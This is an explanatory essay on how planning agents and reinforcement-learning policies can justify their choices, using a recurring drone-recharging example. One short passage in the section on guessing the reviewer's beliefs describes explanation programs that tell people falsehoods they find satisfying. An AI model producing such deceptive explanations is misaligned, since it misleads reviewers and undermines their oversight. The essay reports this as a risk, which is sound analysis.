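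Suppose the reviewer asks why the drone doesn't inspect before recharging. The constraint is then that the drone must inspect before it recharges. This rules out both recharging first and going home without an inspection, so the drone has to inspect now. It may recharge afterwards without losing points, since that no longer delays the inspection. The best plan under the constraint is worth +2, compared with +6 for the original plan, so inspecting first would lose 4 points. The reviewer can confirm this from the model.

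Every plan that satisfies the constrained model is also a plan for the original model, so the constraint can only remove options. If the new plan is better than the original, the original was not the best one available. Krarup and colleagues often found better plans this way when they tested the method on hard problems with randomly generated questions. One question led to a plan that was a third shorter than the original. A reviewer who asks "why not do it this way?" can therefore find a flaw in the planner's answer as well as an explanation of it.

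The paper's main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver two pallets in about 20 minutes. Once Tom has prepared the shelves, it drives to an empty spot, which looks like a waste of time. If the reviewer forbids this move, the delivery takes 23.5 minutes, because Tom is in Jerry's way and has to fetch one of the pallets itself. The reviewer might also ask why Tom prepares a shelf when it could pick up the pallet beside it. Forcing that choice makes the job impossible to finish, because both robots end up holding pallets with no shelf ready, and a robot holding a pallet cannot prepare a shelf.

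A plan can also satisfy the constraint without using the reviewer's suggestion. When Krarup and colleagues forced Tom to prepare an extra shelf, the new plan had Tom prepare it, ignore it and carry on much as before. This shows only that preparing an unused shelf takes time. They then required the extra shelf to contribute to a delivery. In the resulting 29-minute plan, Tom put a pallet on the shelf and immediately picked it up again. The reviewer would have to keep adding constraints to find the best plan that uses the shelf sensibly, if there is one.

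### What people ask about plans

Contrastive replanning is useful only if reviewers ask contrastive questions. To find out whether they do, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people with no background in planning and showed them three animated plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and planes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants watched each animation until they had no more questions. They wrote down 168 questions in total, of which 157 were why-questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive types. The drone questions in the table are invented.

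| Type of question | Number | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than not? | 75 | Why is it recharging at all? |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 | Why is it recharging now instead of inspecting? |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 | Why is it not going home? |
| Why is this action before (or after) that one? | 10 | Why does it recharge before the inspection? |
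| Why is this action outside a certain period? | 6 | Why does it inspect outside the morning slot? |
| Why is this action not earlier (or later)? | 6 | Why does it not inspect an hour sooner? |
| Why is this action not also in a certain period? | 2 | Why is there no inspection between noon and one? |
| Other | 17 | How does the planner work? |

The study supports Miller's view that people who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind, but less strongly than the totals suggest. For two of the three animations, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which favours such questions. For the third, participants could ask anything, and 65 of their 67 questions still began with "why". In the largest group of questions, the foil is the same plan without the action, and the researchers sometimes had to infer it. Only 35 questions named a particular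 action the person had expected instead.

The participants also knew the rules of these simple tasks, while engineers with a new system may not know how it works. Krarup and colleagues mention a drilling automation project in which users at first asked mainly about the model as a whole, to make sure it was correct, and asked about particular actions later, once they trusted it. Replanning does little for users who are still checking the model.

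### Correcting the reviewer's model

A reviewer who believes that the current risk of a forced landing is only 2% will not accept that inspecting now is worth +2. By their calculation, it is worth 10 − 2 = +8, and recharging first is worth +6. Showing the reviewer the two plans again won't help, because their estimate of the risk differs from the one in the planner's model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as finding and correcting such differences.

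Let A be the agent's model of a task and R the reviewer's model of the same task. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π under model M, which is infinite if π fails to reach the goal, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan under M. The agent's plan π has the lowest cost in its own model, so C(π, A) = C\*(A). The plan needs explaining if C(π, R) > C\*(R), which means that the reviewer thinks another plan would cost less or that this one would fail.

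An explanation is a set of corrections to the reviewer's model R, each of which makes R agree with the agent's model A on one more fact. The corrected model is R′. The explanation is complete if the agent's plan π is optimal in R′ as well as in A, which means that C(π, R′) = C\*(R′). A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. To find it, a program starts from R and searches through combinations of corrections, checking whether each one makes the plan optimal.

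The paper illustrates this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucked its arm. The person's model differs from the robot's in three ways, but telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the action.

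The drone's planner chooses the plan with the highest expected value. The reviewer who believes the risk is 2% also needs one correction, from 2% to the planner's figure of 8%. At 8%, the expected value of inspecting now falls from +8 to +2, and recharging first becomes the better plan. The explanation leaves out the delay and the penalty for a forced landing because the reviewer already agrees with the planner about those. The better plan changes at a risk of 4%, so to settle the disagreement an engineer only has to establish whether the true risk is above or below 4%.

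A short explanation may stop working when the reviewer learns more. Another reviewer might believe that the present risk is 2% when it is 8%, that the penalty for a delay is 2 points when it is 3, and that the penalty for a forced landing is 40 points when it is 100.

| Corrections made | Inspect now | Recharge first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Risk | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Risk and delay | 6.8 | 6.6 |
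| Risk and penalty | 2 | 7 |
| Risk, penalty and delay | 2 | 6 |

Correcting the risk alone is a minimally complete explanation, because it makes recharging the better plan. But if the reviewer later learns the true penalty for a delay, inspecting now looks better again, and the drone's choice seems wrong even though everything the reviewer has learned is true. Correcting both the risk and the penalty avoids this problem. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if it remains complete whichever other differences the person learns about. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) describes a minimally monotonic explanation as the shortest one that no further update can invalidate.

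The explanation of Fetch's behaviour is not monotonic either. Someone who learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers the torso, will think the robot has skipped a step.

Listing every difference between the two models is always complete and monotonic, but the list may be very long. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the plan is quick, but may miss the one that matters. If the reviewer wrongly believed that the drone could swap its battery at the tower, such a list would not correct the mistake, because the plan contains no battery swap. For a single question, the minimally complete explanation is probably the best of these. The monotonic one is more useful to an engineer who will keep studying the system.

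### Reading reasons from a tree of goals

Instead of searching for plans, some agents choose among short plans that programmers wrote in advance, based on their goals and current beliefs. These are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Their plans form a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into smaller goals and finally into actions. At some branches the agent has to do everything below it in the tree, and at others it selects one option. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how a program can extract reasons from such a tree.

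To explain an action, the program climbs from the action to the top of the tree and collects three kinds of factor:

- **Goals** that the action serves.
- **Beliefs** that made the action possible, or that ruled out other options.
- **Preferences** for the selected option over others that were available.

In Winikoff's example, an agent has three ways to get coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has better coffee, but it is available only when she is in her office. Shop coffee is good but expensive. The agent takes its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. Asked why it took its own card, it gives six factors. Its goal was to get kitchen coffee. It had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office. It preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee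 to shop coffee.

If the question is "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program keeps only two factors, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that one. Both come from the part of the tree where the two actions diverge. The program drops the goal of getting kitchen coffee because both cards serve it. It drops Ann and the shop because they belong to the earlier choice of where to get coffee, which would have been the same with either card. It also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those actions if they had seemed odd.

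If the person does not name a foil, the program explains why the agent chose its action over each alternative and combines the explanations. The result is longer because it includes every factor that is relevant to at least one of those alternatives.

Winikoff measured the saving on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, settings modelled on a tree that other researchers had written for an earlier study. For every action in every tree, the program produced a full explanation and one for each valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same however long the full one became. The method should therefore cope with larger agents. The test measured only length, though, and random trees can't show whether the remaining factors are the ones a reviewer needs. (Winikoff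 also tried the explanations on people, with mixed results.)

In the basic version of the method, a reported preference is closer to a restatement of the agent's choice than to a reason for it, because the program infers the preference from the choice itself. If two options were available and the agent selected one, the program reports that the agent preferred that one, even if a bug caused the selection. A drone built this way might report that it "preferred" recharging to inspecting now, without giving the 8% or any other figure that a reviewer could dispute. Programmers can add each option's effects on things like cost and quality to the tree, which allows the program to explain why one option ranked higher.

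### When the model is wrong

A reason can accurately reflect the planning model and still be false because the model is wrong. Suppose the 8% figure came from an old battery, and the risk with the new one is 3%. Inspecting now would be worth +7, more than the +6 for recharging first. The planner would still recharge, and replanning would still give +6 for recharging first and +2 for inspecting now. Model reconciliation would change the reviewer's estimate of the risk from 2% to 8%, even though 2% is closer to the true figure. Checking the new plan against the original model wouldn't reveal the error either, since that model contains it.

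Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a reviewer who disagrees and gets the agent's model changed instead of the reviewer's. But their algorithm changes only the reviewer's model, so a person has to decide which model is right. To do that, the reviewer needs evidence from outside either model, such as data from the battery.

Anything the designers left out of the model, such as the danger to people under the flight path, is harder to catch because reviewers cannot easily ask about it. In Krarup and colleagues' system, a question must use the names of actions and objects in the model, so a reviewer could not ask why the drone flies over a school if the model contains no schools.

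### Guessing what the reviewer believes

Model reconciliation also needs the reviewer's model, which nobody can observe directly. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues assumed that the program had this model, in the same formal language as the agent's own, and that the person could find the best plan in a model as well as the planner could. A reviewer who has every fact right may still be unable to work through thousands of possible plans, and correcting their facts will not help.

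Later work has tried to explain plans with less knowledge of the person's model. According to the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, some programs look for an explanation that works for a whole set of models the person might hold, and others estimate the person's model from the foil. For the drone, a reviewer who asks "why not inspect now?" probably believes that the risk is below 4%, that a forced landing would do little harm, or that a delay would do a lot, but the question alone isn't enough to tell which.

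*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect people to give an assistive robot their entire mental model. It proposes using a language model to predict how the person's model differs from the robot's, based on the person's question and the robot's own data. This makes the method far more practical, but if the prediction is wrong, the explanation would correct a mistake the person never made.

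Sometimes the reader is not known in advance, so the system cannot model their beliefs. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) deals with reports for the next worker on a task, who may not have been chosen when the report is due. Its system therefore assembles the best available account of the task's state without tailoring it to a particular reader's beliefs. A decision record poses the same problem, since its reader may be an accident investigator two years later. Contrastive replanning avoids this problem if the planner and the model still exist, because the investigator can supply the foil during the investigation.

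A program that adapts its explanations to a person's beliefs could also mislead that person. In the original method, every correction has to agree with the agent's model. The survey describes later work that relaxes this requirement and generates false explanations that people find satisfying. For example, the reviewer who believed the risk was 2% would also accept recharging if the program falsely stated that a forced landing loses 500 points. Inspecting now would then seem to be worth 0 points, and recharging first +2. Someone would have to compare the explanation with the agent's actual model to discover that it was false.

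### When replanning fails

Every contrastive question requires a new plan, and the planner may not find one in time. Krarup and colleagues measured this on 840 constrained problems built from random questions about space-station schedules, freight depots and lifts. For each original problem, the median extra planning time was under four seconds. Some questions took nearly two minutes longer than the original, while others were faster because the constraint narrowed the search. The planner found no plan for 86 problems within the time limit, which was three minutes for most of them. Questions that forbade an action were the most troublesome, accounting for 30 of these failures.

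A failure of this kind may mean that the foil is impossible, which would be an excellent reason for not choosing it, or that the planner needed more time. Krarup and colleagues could not tell which had happened in those 86 cases.

The ambiguity is worse for hybrid systems, such as real drones, which combine discrete decisions with quantities that change continuously, such as speed. Planning for these systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Sarwar (2026), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applies contrastive replanning to them and adds a way to prove that a foil is impossible within a set bound. A program analyses which states the system can reach within that bound. If none of them satisfies the goal, no plan exists within the bound, though a longer one might.

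Reviewers will then want to know why the task can't be done. Sarwar proposes two kinds of answer. One uses an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, though dropping any one would allow the rest to be. For the drone, these might be a ten-minute inspection, the battery's current charge and a minimum charge on landing. The reviewer can see that relaxing any of the three would make the flight possible. The other kind of answer is based on waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through. These divide the task into smaller problems, which the program can analyse separately.

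Brandao, Coles and Magazzeni (2021) explain why one robot path is better than another by simplifying the navigation graph, the network of places and connections from which the planner builds paths. If the drone flew around a wood, for instance, this kind of explanation could identify the part of the map that made the direct path worse.

Finding the shortest explanation is also computationally hard. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) considers knowledge expressed as logical statements and explanations that ignore what the reader already believes. Even in this case, deciding whether an explanation of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists generally believe is harder than NP-complete. Designers of large systems may have to accept explanations that are somewhat longer than necessary.

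### Explaining a difference in cost

When replanning succeeds, it shows that the foil is worse and by how much, but not why. In a second study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to question the warehouse plan. Those who saw the differences and costs highlighted were more satisfied than those who saw only the two plans, but several of them wanted more, including one who asked for the logic behind the choice of a specific action. Replanning meets two of the four tests, since it identifies the alternative and gives the reviewer something to check, but it does not identify the deciding factor or a change that would have reversed the choice.

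*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a planning conference, describes a way to find the factor that explains why one plan is better than another. A program removes a detail from the planning model, a step known as abstraction, and again compares the best plan with the best plan that meets the reviewer's constraint. If the gap between them has closed, the detail was a cause of the difference. Suppose a delivery takes longer with Truck 2 than with Truck 1. "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" only describes the difference. If the two trucks become equally fast once the program removes the weight limit on a bridge, the weight limit explains why Truck 2 was slower.

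Two measures show how good such an explanation is. Convergence is 1 minus the new gap divided by the old gap, so it equals 1 if the gap has closed completely. Perturbation is the change in the cost of the best plan, divided by its original cost, and is 0 if that cost has stayed the same. Ideally, the abstraction closes the gap and leaves the original problem otherwise undisturbed. The same calculation works for the drone, with expected value in place of cost:

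| Change to the drone's model | Best plan | Best plan that inspects before recharging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| No penalty for delay | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| No risk of a forced landing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Present risk lowered to 4% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Removing the delay penalty widens the gap, so the delay cannot be the reason for recharging first. Removing the risk closes the gap, which identifies the risk as the cause. But it also raises the value of the best plan from 6 to 10, a perturbation of about 0.67, because a drone that faces no risk does not need to recharge. Lowering the present risk to 4% closes the gap with no perturbation. Since 4% is also the threshold at which the choice would have changed, this result supplies both pieces of information that replanning left out.

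To test whether people explain plans in this way, Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four tasks, which involved deliveries, a satellite, a building project and a planetary rover. For each task, participants saw the best plan and then explained why each of two constraints made it worse or impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference. The researchers could match 151 of the 160 (94%) to at least one abstraction.

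That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted almost any condition, duration or quantity that a participant mentioned. Removing these details from the planning models was a more informative test. For 60% of the 265 details that participants cited, removal closed the gap completely, and in about four-fifths of those cases it did so without disturbing the original problem. For another 48, removal made no difference to the gap. In the satellite task, for example, people often blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else.

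People seem to look for the kind of cause that abstraction can find, but they are often wrong about which details matter, and a program can test each one. The researchers have begun using these results to guide an automatic search for explanations. Their participants wrote explanations but did not have to rely on any, so we don't know from this study whether receiving such an explanation makes a reviewer more likely to notice a bad plan.

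## Reasons for the choices of a learned policy

A planner can explain its choices only because somebody wrote a planning model. For many tasks, such as walking over rough ground or playing a video game from the screen image, nobody can write an adequate model, so engineers often use reinforcement learning instead. The agent tries actions and receives points, called rewards, for the results. A training program adjusts the policy so the agent collects more reward over time. The policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose constants come from training rather than a programmer.

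Suppose the drone's manufacturer replaces the planner with such a network. The network receives the battery level, the wind speed and the distance to the tower, and returns a Q-value for each action. Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward the drone will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. The drone takes the action with the highest Q-value. A perfectly trained network would return the same three totals as the planner. But the planner calculated them from a risk of 8% and a penalty of 100 points, which the reviewer could look up. The network has no entry for either, because training adjusts its constants only to make the totals accurate and doesn't record what the constants stand for. Some training methods give the reviewer even less information, because they produce networks that return a probability for each action and no totals.

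Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider it intractable to explain an agent's entire network by explaining each parameter, so even experts cannot tell why the agent chose a specific action.

Some researchers keep the neural network and try to explain its choices afterwards. Others want to replace it with a policy that people can read. Rudin argued in 2019 for using readable models in high-stakes decisions generally. In Rudin's view, any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. *SPOT* (2025) applies the distinction between readable models and after-the-fact explanations to agents. It favours small decision trees, which a person can follow by hand from the agent's situation to its action.

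### Splitting the value of a choice

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives the example of a racing car that swerves. The car's Q-values show that swerving had the highest total, but not whether the car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. The paper's method relies on the fact that designers often build a reward by adding up several kinds of points. If the training program keeps these separate, the agent learns a separate estimate for each.

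Let *c* stand for one type of reward, such as the penalty for delay. The reward is the sum of its types, R(*s*, *a*) = Σ R_c(*s*, *a*), and the Q-value divides in the same way, Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q_c(*s*, *a*). The agent still takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action *a*₁ to action *a*₂, a program subtracts the parts of one from the parts of the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(*s*, *a*₁) − Q_c(*s*, *a*₂)

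For the drone, with recharging as *a*₁ and inspecting now as *a*₂, this gives:

| Type of reward | Recharge first | Inspect now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Delay | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Forced landing | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Total | +6 | +2 | +4 |

Recharging is 7 points better on risk and 3 points worse on delay, so it wins by 4.

A reward with a dozen types would produce a long list of differences. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the term for agents with a known model of their environment. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a version for comparing two actions of a learned policy, which a program can compute in four steps:

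1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages. Call the total *d*.
2. Collect advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds *d*.
3. Add up the collected advantages again without the smallest one. Call this total *v*.
4. Collect disadvantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds *v*.

Steps 3 and 4 show why the explanation needs every advantage it lists. Suppose recharging were 5 points better on risk and 4 points better on image quality, but 6 points worse on delay and 1 point worse on battery wear. Then *d* is 7, so the explanation needs both advantages to outweigh it. Without image quality, *v* is 5, which the delay alone outweighs. The explanation therefore lists risk, image quality and delay, and omits battery wear.

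In the original drone example, *d* is 3 and the 7-point advantage on risk is enough. If the foil is going home, recharging has an advantage of 10 for the inspection and disadvantages of 3 for delay and 1 for risk. The explanation then lists the inspection and the delay but omits the remaining risk of a forced landing, so a reviewer who worries about that risk would need to ask for the full table.

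Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, tried reward decomposition on an agent that gathers fruit on a grid where lightning can strike. The reward had nine types, one for each of the eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one comparison, three advantages worth a total of 0.22 outweighed disadvantages worth 0.20. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single advantage was enough to outweigh the disadvantages. That is encouraging, though a real task may have more advantages of similar size.

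Reward decomposition identifies the alternative and the deciding factor, two of the four things an auditable reason needs. It partly supplies a third, a change that would have reversed the choice. The drone would have inspected immediately if recharging had been less than 3 points better on risk, but the reviewer can't tell which battery level or wind speed would have narrowed the gap that far. The −8 for a forced landing could also mean an 8% chance of losing 100 points or an 80% chance of losing 10. An engineer can provide the fourth, an independent check, by flying the "inspect now" option many times in a simulator and averaging the penalties.

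The explanation is faithful in one important respect, because the agent does choose by comparing the sums of these parts. It does not explain why the network returned −8. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them.

### Errors in the parts

The parts can look reasonable and still be wrong. HRA, an older training method, learned each part as if the agent would afterwards do whatever was best for that part alone. In the drone's case, the inspection part would be learned as if the drone inspects the tower after recharging, and the forced-landing part as if it goes home without inspecting. The total for recharging would be 10 − 3 + 0 = +7 instead of +6, because it combines two outcomes that cannot both happen.

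In a small grid world tested by Juozapaitis and colleagues, an agent trained with Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) stood directly below a treasure chest and walked into a wall until time ran out. HRA estimates the value of each action in parts, one for each type of reward. The agent's estimates included extra gold for every action except the one that took the treasure and ended the game. The gold estimate counted gold that the agent could fetch later, and the treasure estimate counted treasure that it could still take. The researchers' method avoids this problem by updating every part as if the agent will next take the action with the best total. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values when a program stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although their network's estimates did come close to the correct values in the grid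 world.

The method has helped engineers find faults that a total would have hidden. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that near the ground, where the agent should mostly have been avoiding a crash, its choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add as hints to speed up training. Some networks also predicted large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive. The researchers traced this to small errors early in training that later updates amplified. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extEnds decomposition to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value, to help engineers find out why training failed. With these methods, the values explain the action less directly, because the network that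 estimates them doesn't choose the action.

Reward decomposition normally has to be in place before training. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska) explains the choices of already-trained controllers by estimating each type of future reward separately. The method is aimed at computer systems, where the reward tends to divide naturally. A reward that consists only of a point for winning a game can't be divided this way.

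### Heat maps and the stories people tell about them

When a policy works from images, the most familiar explanation is a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the picture that influence the output. One way to make one is to blur each small region of the picture in turn, rerun the network, and colour the region by how much the output changes. *Visualizing And Understanding Atari Agents* introduced such a method for agents that play 1980s video games, and presented it as a way to see whether agents make decisions for the right reasons.

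Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers were using saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, 40 of which went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations based on saliency maps by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. The saliency map seemed to confirm this by highlighting the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the picture,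 the highlighting did not follow the tunnel. The agent's response depended heavily on location.

In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. Different changes to the score affected the agent's play by different amounts, but the score's saliency followed much the same pattern each time, so reviewers could not tell from the saliency map which changes ruined the agent's play and which did little harm. The researchers also suspected that the agent tracked nearby enemies, but moving enemies closer or further away barely changed the enemies' saliency.

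Blurring pixels produces pictures that the game could never show, so the network's reaction to them may be a poor guide to how it acts in normal play. More importantly, a heat map marks only a place, and the reviewer supplies the reason. Even if the map highlights the tunnel, it is still a hypothesis that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment. Their results, from only two games and one training method, don't show that saliency maps always mislead, but they do show that a convincing map is weak evidence for the explanation drawn from it.

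Researchers usually measure a map's quality by removing the features it marks as critical and checking whether the agent performs much worse (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). This test can't establish that the agent aimed at tunnels, because removing the bright tunnel could make the agent perform much worse even if it had no such aim.

### Explaining an action by its effects

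A more natural answer for the drone's reviewer would start with the action and follow its consequences. Recharging raises the battery level, which lowers the chance of a forced landing, which saves points. Prashan Madumal and colleagues produce answers like this from a causal model. Designers first draw a diagram of which quantities affect which others and which actions change them. A program then uses the agent's experience to estimate the strength of each link. It answers "why recharge?" by following the links from the action to the reward, and "why not inspect now?" by comparing the results it predicts for the two actions.

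*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up from the same group, describes the general approach as building an approximate model of the agent and generating explanations from it. An explanation can therefore be true of the world but false of the policy. If the battery ran low only in the afternoon during training, the network might have learned to recharge in the afternoon, but the explanation generated from the diagram would still be about the battery. An engineer could expose the mistake by simulating a low battery in the morning.

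Newer methods predict the future in more detail. A Q-value combines the rewards an agent expects from all future steps into one number, so it doesn't show when each is expected. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, instead explain an action by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* splits the expected reward by time to estimate when the agent expects a reward, how large it will be and how confident the estimate is. Agents already trained to play Atari games needed only some retraining to produce these estimates, and their scores barely dropped. For the drone, such a forecast might show a risk of −8 concentrated in the flight back from the tower, so the reviewer would know to examine that part of the flight.

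Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A program can use this model to simulate both the chosen action and the foil, and show the reviewer the predicted outcomes side by side. This resembles the contrastive replanning of Krarup and colleagues, but uses a learned model instead of a written one. The explanation is more likely to be faithful if the agent uses the world model to choose its actions. If a separate policy network chooses, the predicted outcomes can justify the choice without having caused it. In either case, an error in the world model will carry over into the explanation.

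### Showing the moments that matter

Reviewers may want to know how an agent generally behaves before they ask about one action, but they can't watch thousands of hours of flights. A policy summary gives them a short selection of clips instead. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, selects states in which the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. The drone's low-battery decision has a gap of 6, since recharging is worth +6 and going home is worth 0. The gap would be close to 0 at a moment in mid-flight when a small turn left or right makes little difference, so the summary would leave that moment out.

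A summary that chooses clips by the gap in Q-values between actions can miss the moments that the agent has misjudged, because the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. If the reward doesn't account for danger to people on the ground, flying over a school and flying round it will have almost the same Q-value, and the summary will leave that clip out.

Cheng and colleagues describe StateMask, which identifies important moments by experiment instead. It trains a second network to replace the agent's action with a random one as often as possible without much effect on the final reward. The steps where the network keeps the agent's action are considered critical. This gives better evidence that a step mattered to the reward, but neither method explains why the agent acted as it did. Summaries are useful for deciding which choices to question.

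### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the battery below 40%?", that ends in an action. If the tree flies the drone, the tests that led to an action are its cause, and no separate explanation is necessary. But a good tree is hard to find. *SPOT* notes that finding the best one for a task of this kind is generally NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently for every case. Researchers therefore often train a network first and then copy its behavior with a tree.

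The best-known copying method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

1. The trained network plays, and the program records the states it meets and the action it takes in each.
2. The program fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays, and the program records the states that the tree reaches.
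4. The network supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states, and the program adds these to the records.
5. The program fits a new tree to a sample of all the records so far, in which states with more at stake appear more often. It repeats steps 3 to 5 many times and keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because a slightly inaccurate tree will drift into situations the network never reached, and the tree needs examples of what to do there. In step 5, VIPER weights each state by V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*), the difference in value between following the network and taking the worst available action. HIGHLIGHTS uses nearly the same quantity to select clips.

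On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. An earlier method that treated all states alike needed 7,967 nodes. The tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, whereas the network received screen images.

Engineers can also prove that a decision tree has certain properties. Bastani and colleagues used a theorem prover to check whether a 31-node tree could ever lose a simplified version of Pong. They found that it could, because the paddle sometimes wobbled and missed when the ball started near the edge of the screen. They added one test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The original network did not miss this ball, but they had no way to tell whether it had other faults.

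For the full version of Pong, it took under three seconds per state to calculate how far the inputs could move before the tree chose a different action. A similar calculation for a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states, and did not finish within an hour for a fifth. A reviewer who wants to know what change would have reversed a choice can therefore get an exact answer from a tree, often sooner than from a network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers and reports that methods for finding such changes are under-represented in the field.

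Readable policies can also take the form of short programs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that imitated it. A programmer supplied a "sketch" of the program's general form, which consisted of a set of standard controllers and conditions for switching between them. The search filled in the conditions and numbers. One resulting program for the accelerator uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. A reader can see that the car eases off when it strays from the centre. Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish the race, so the method depends on someone already knowing roughly what a good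 policy looks like.

An explanation may make the cause of an action clear without justifying the action. The firmware rule is a decision tree with one test, so it shows why the drone went to the dock, but not why the threshold is 40% or whether the trip was worthwhile. Reward decomposition helps show whether the trip was worthwhile, but not what triggered it. An engineer could combine the two by using the tree to control a simulated drone and totaling each type of reward separately.

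### What a readable policy costs

Verma and colleagues' program was slower than the network it copied. It took 1 minute 2 seconds per lap on an easy track, compared with 54 seconds for the network, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on a harder one, compared with 1 minute 50 seconds. On four tracks not used in training, the program finished and the network crashed. Many researchers took results like this as evidence that readable policies perform better in new situations.

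In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the program could finish unfamiliar tracks because it drove slowly. They trained new networks with a smaller reward for speed. Of 30 networks trained on the easy track, 13 learned to complete it, and about 70% to 75% of those also finished each unfamiliar track. Only 4 of the 15 trained on the harder track learned to complete it, but all 4 also finished both unfamiliar tracks they were tested on. A network trained to drive cautiously can therefore match much of the program's success on unfamiliar tracks, so readability alone is not a reason to expect a policy to handle them.

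More recent results for trees vary greatly by task. Ringer and Tokic copied networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves (end points) in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026). Higher scores are better on every task in the table.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Swimming | 355 | 355 |
| Landing on the moon | 149 | 233 |
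| Running on two legs in simulation (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

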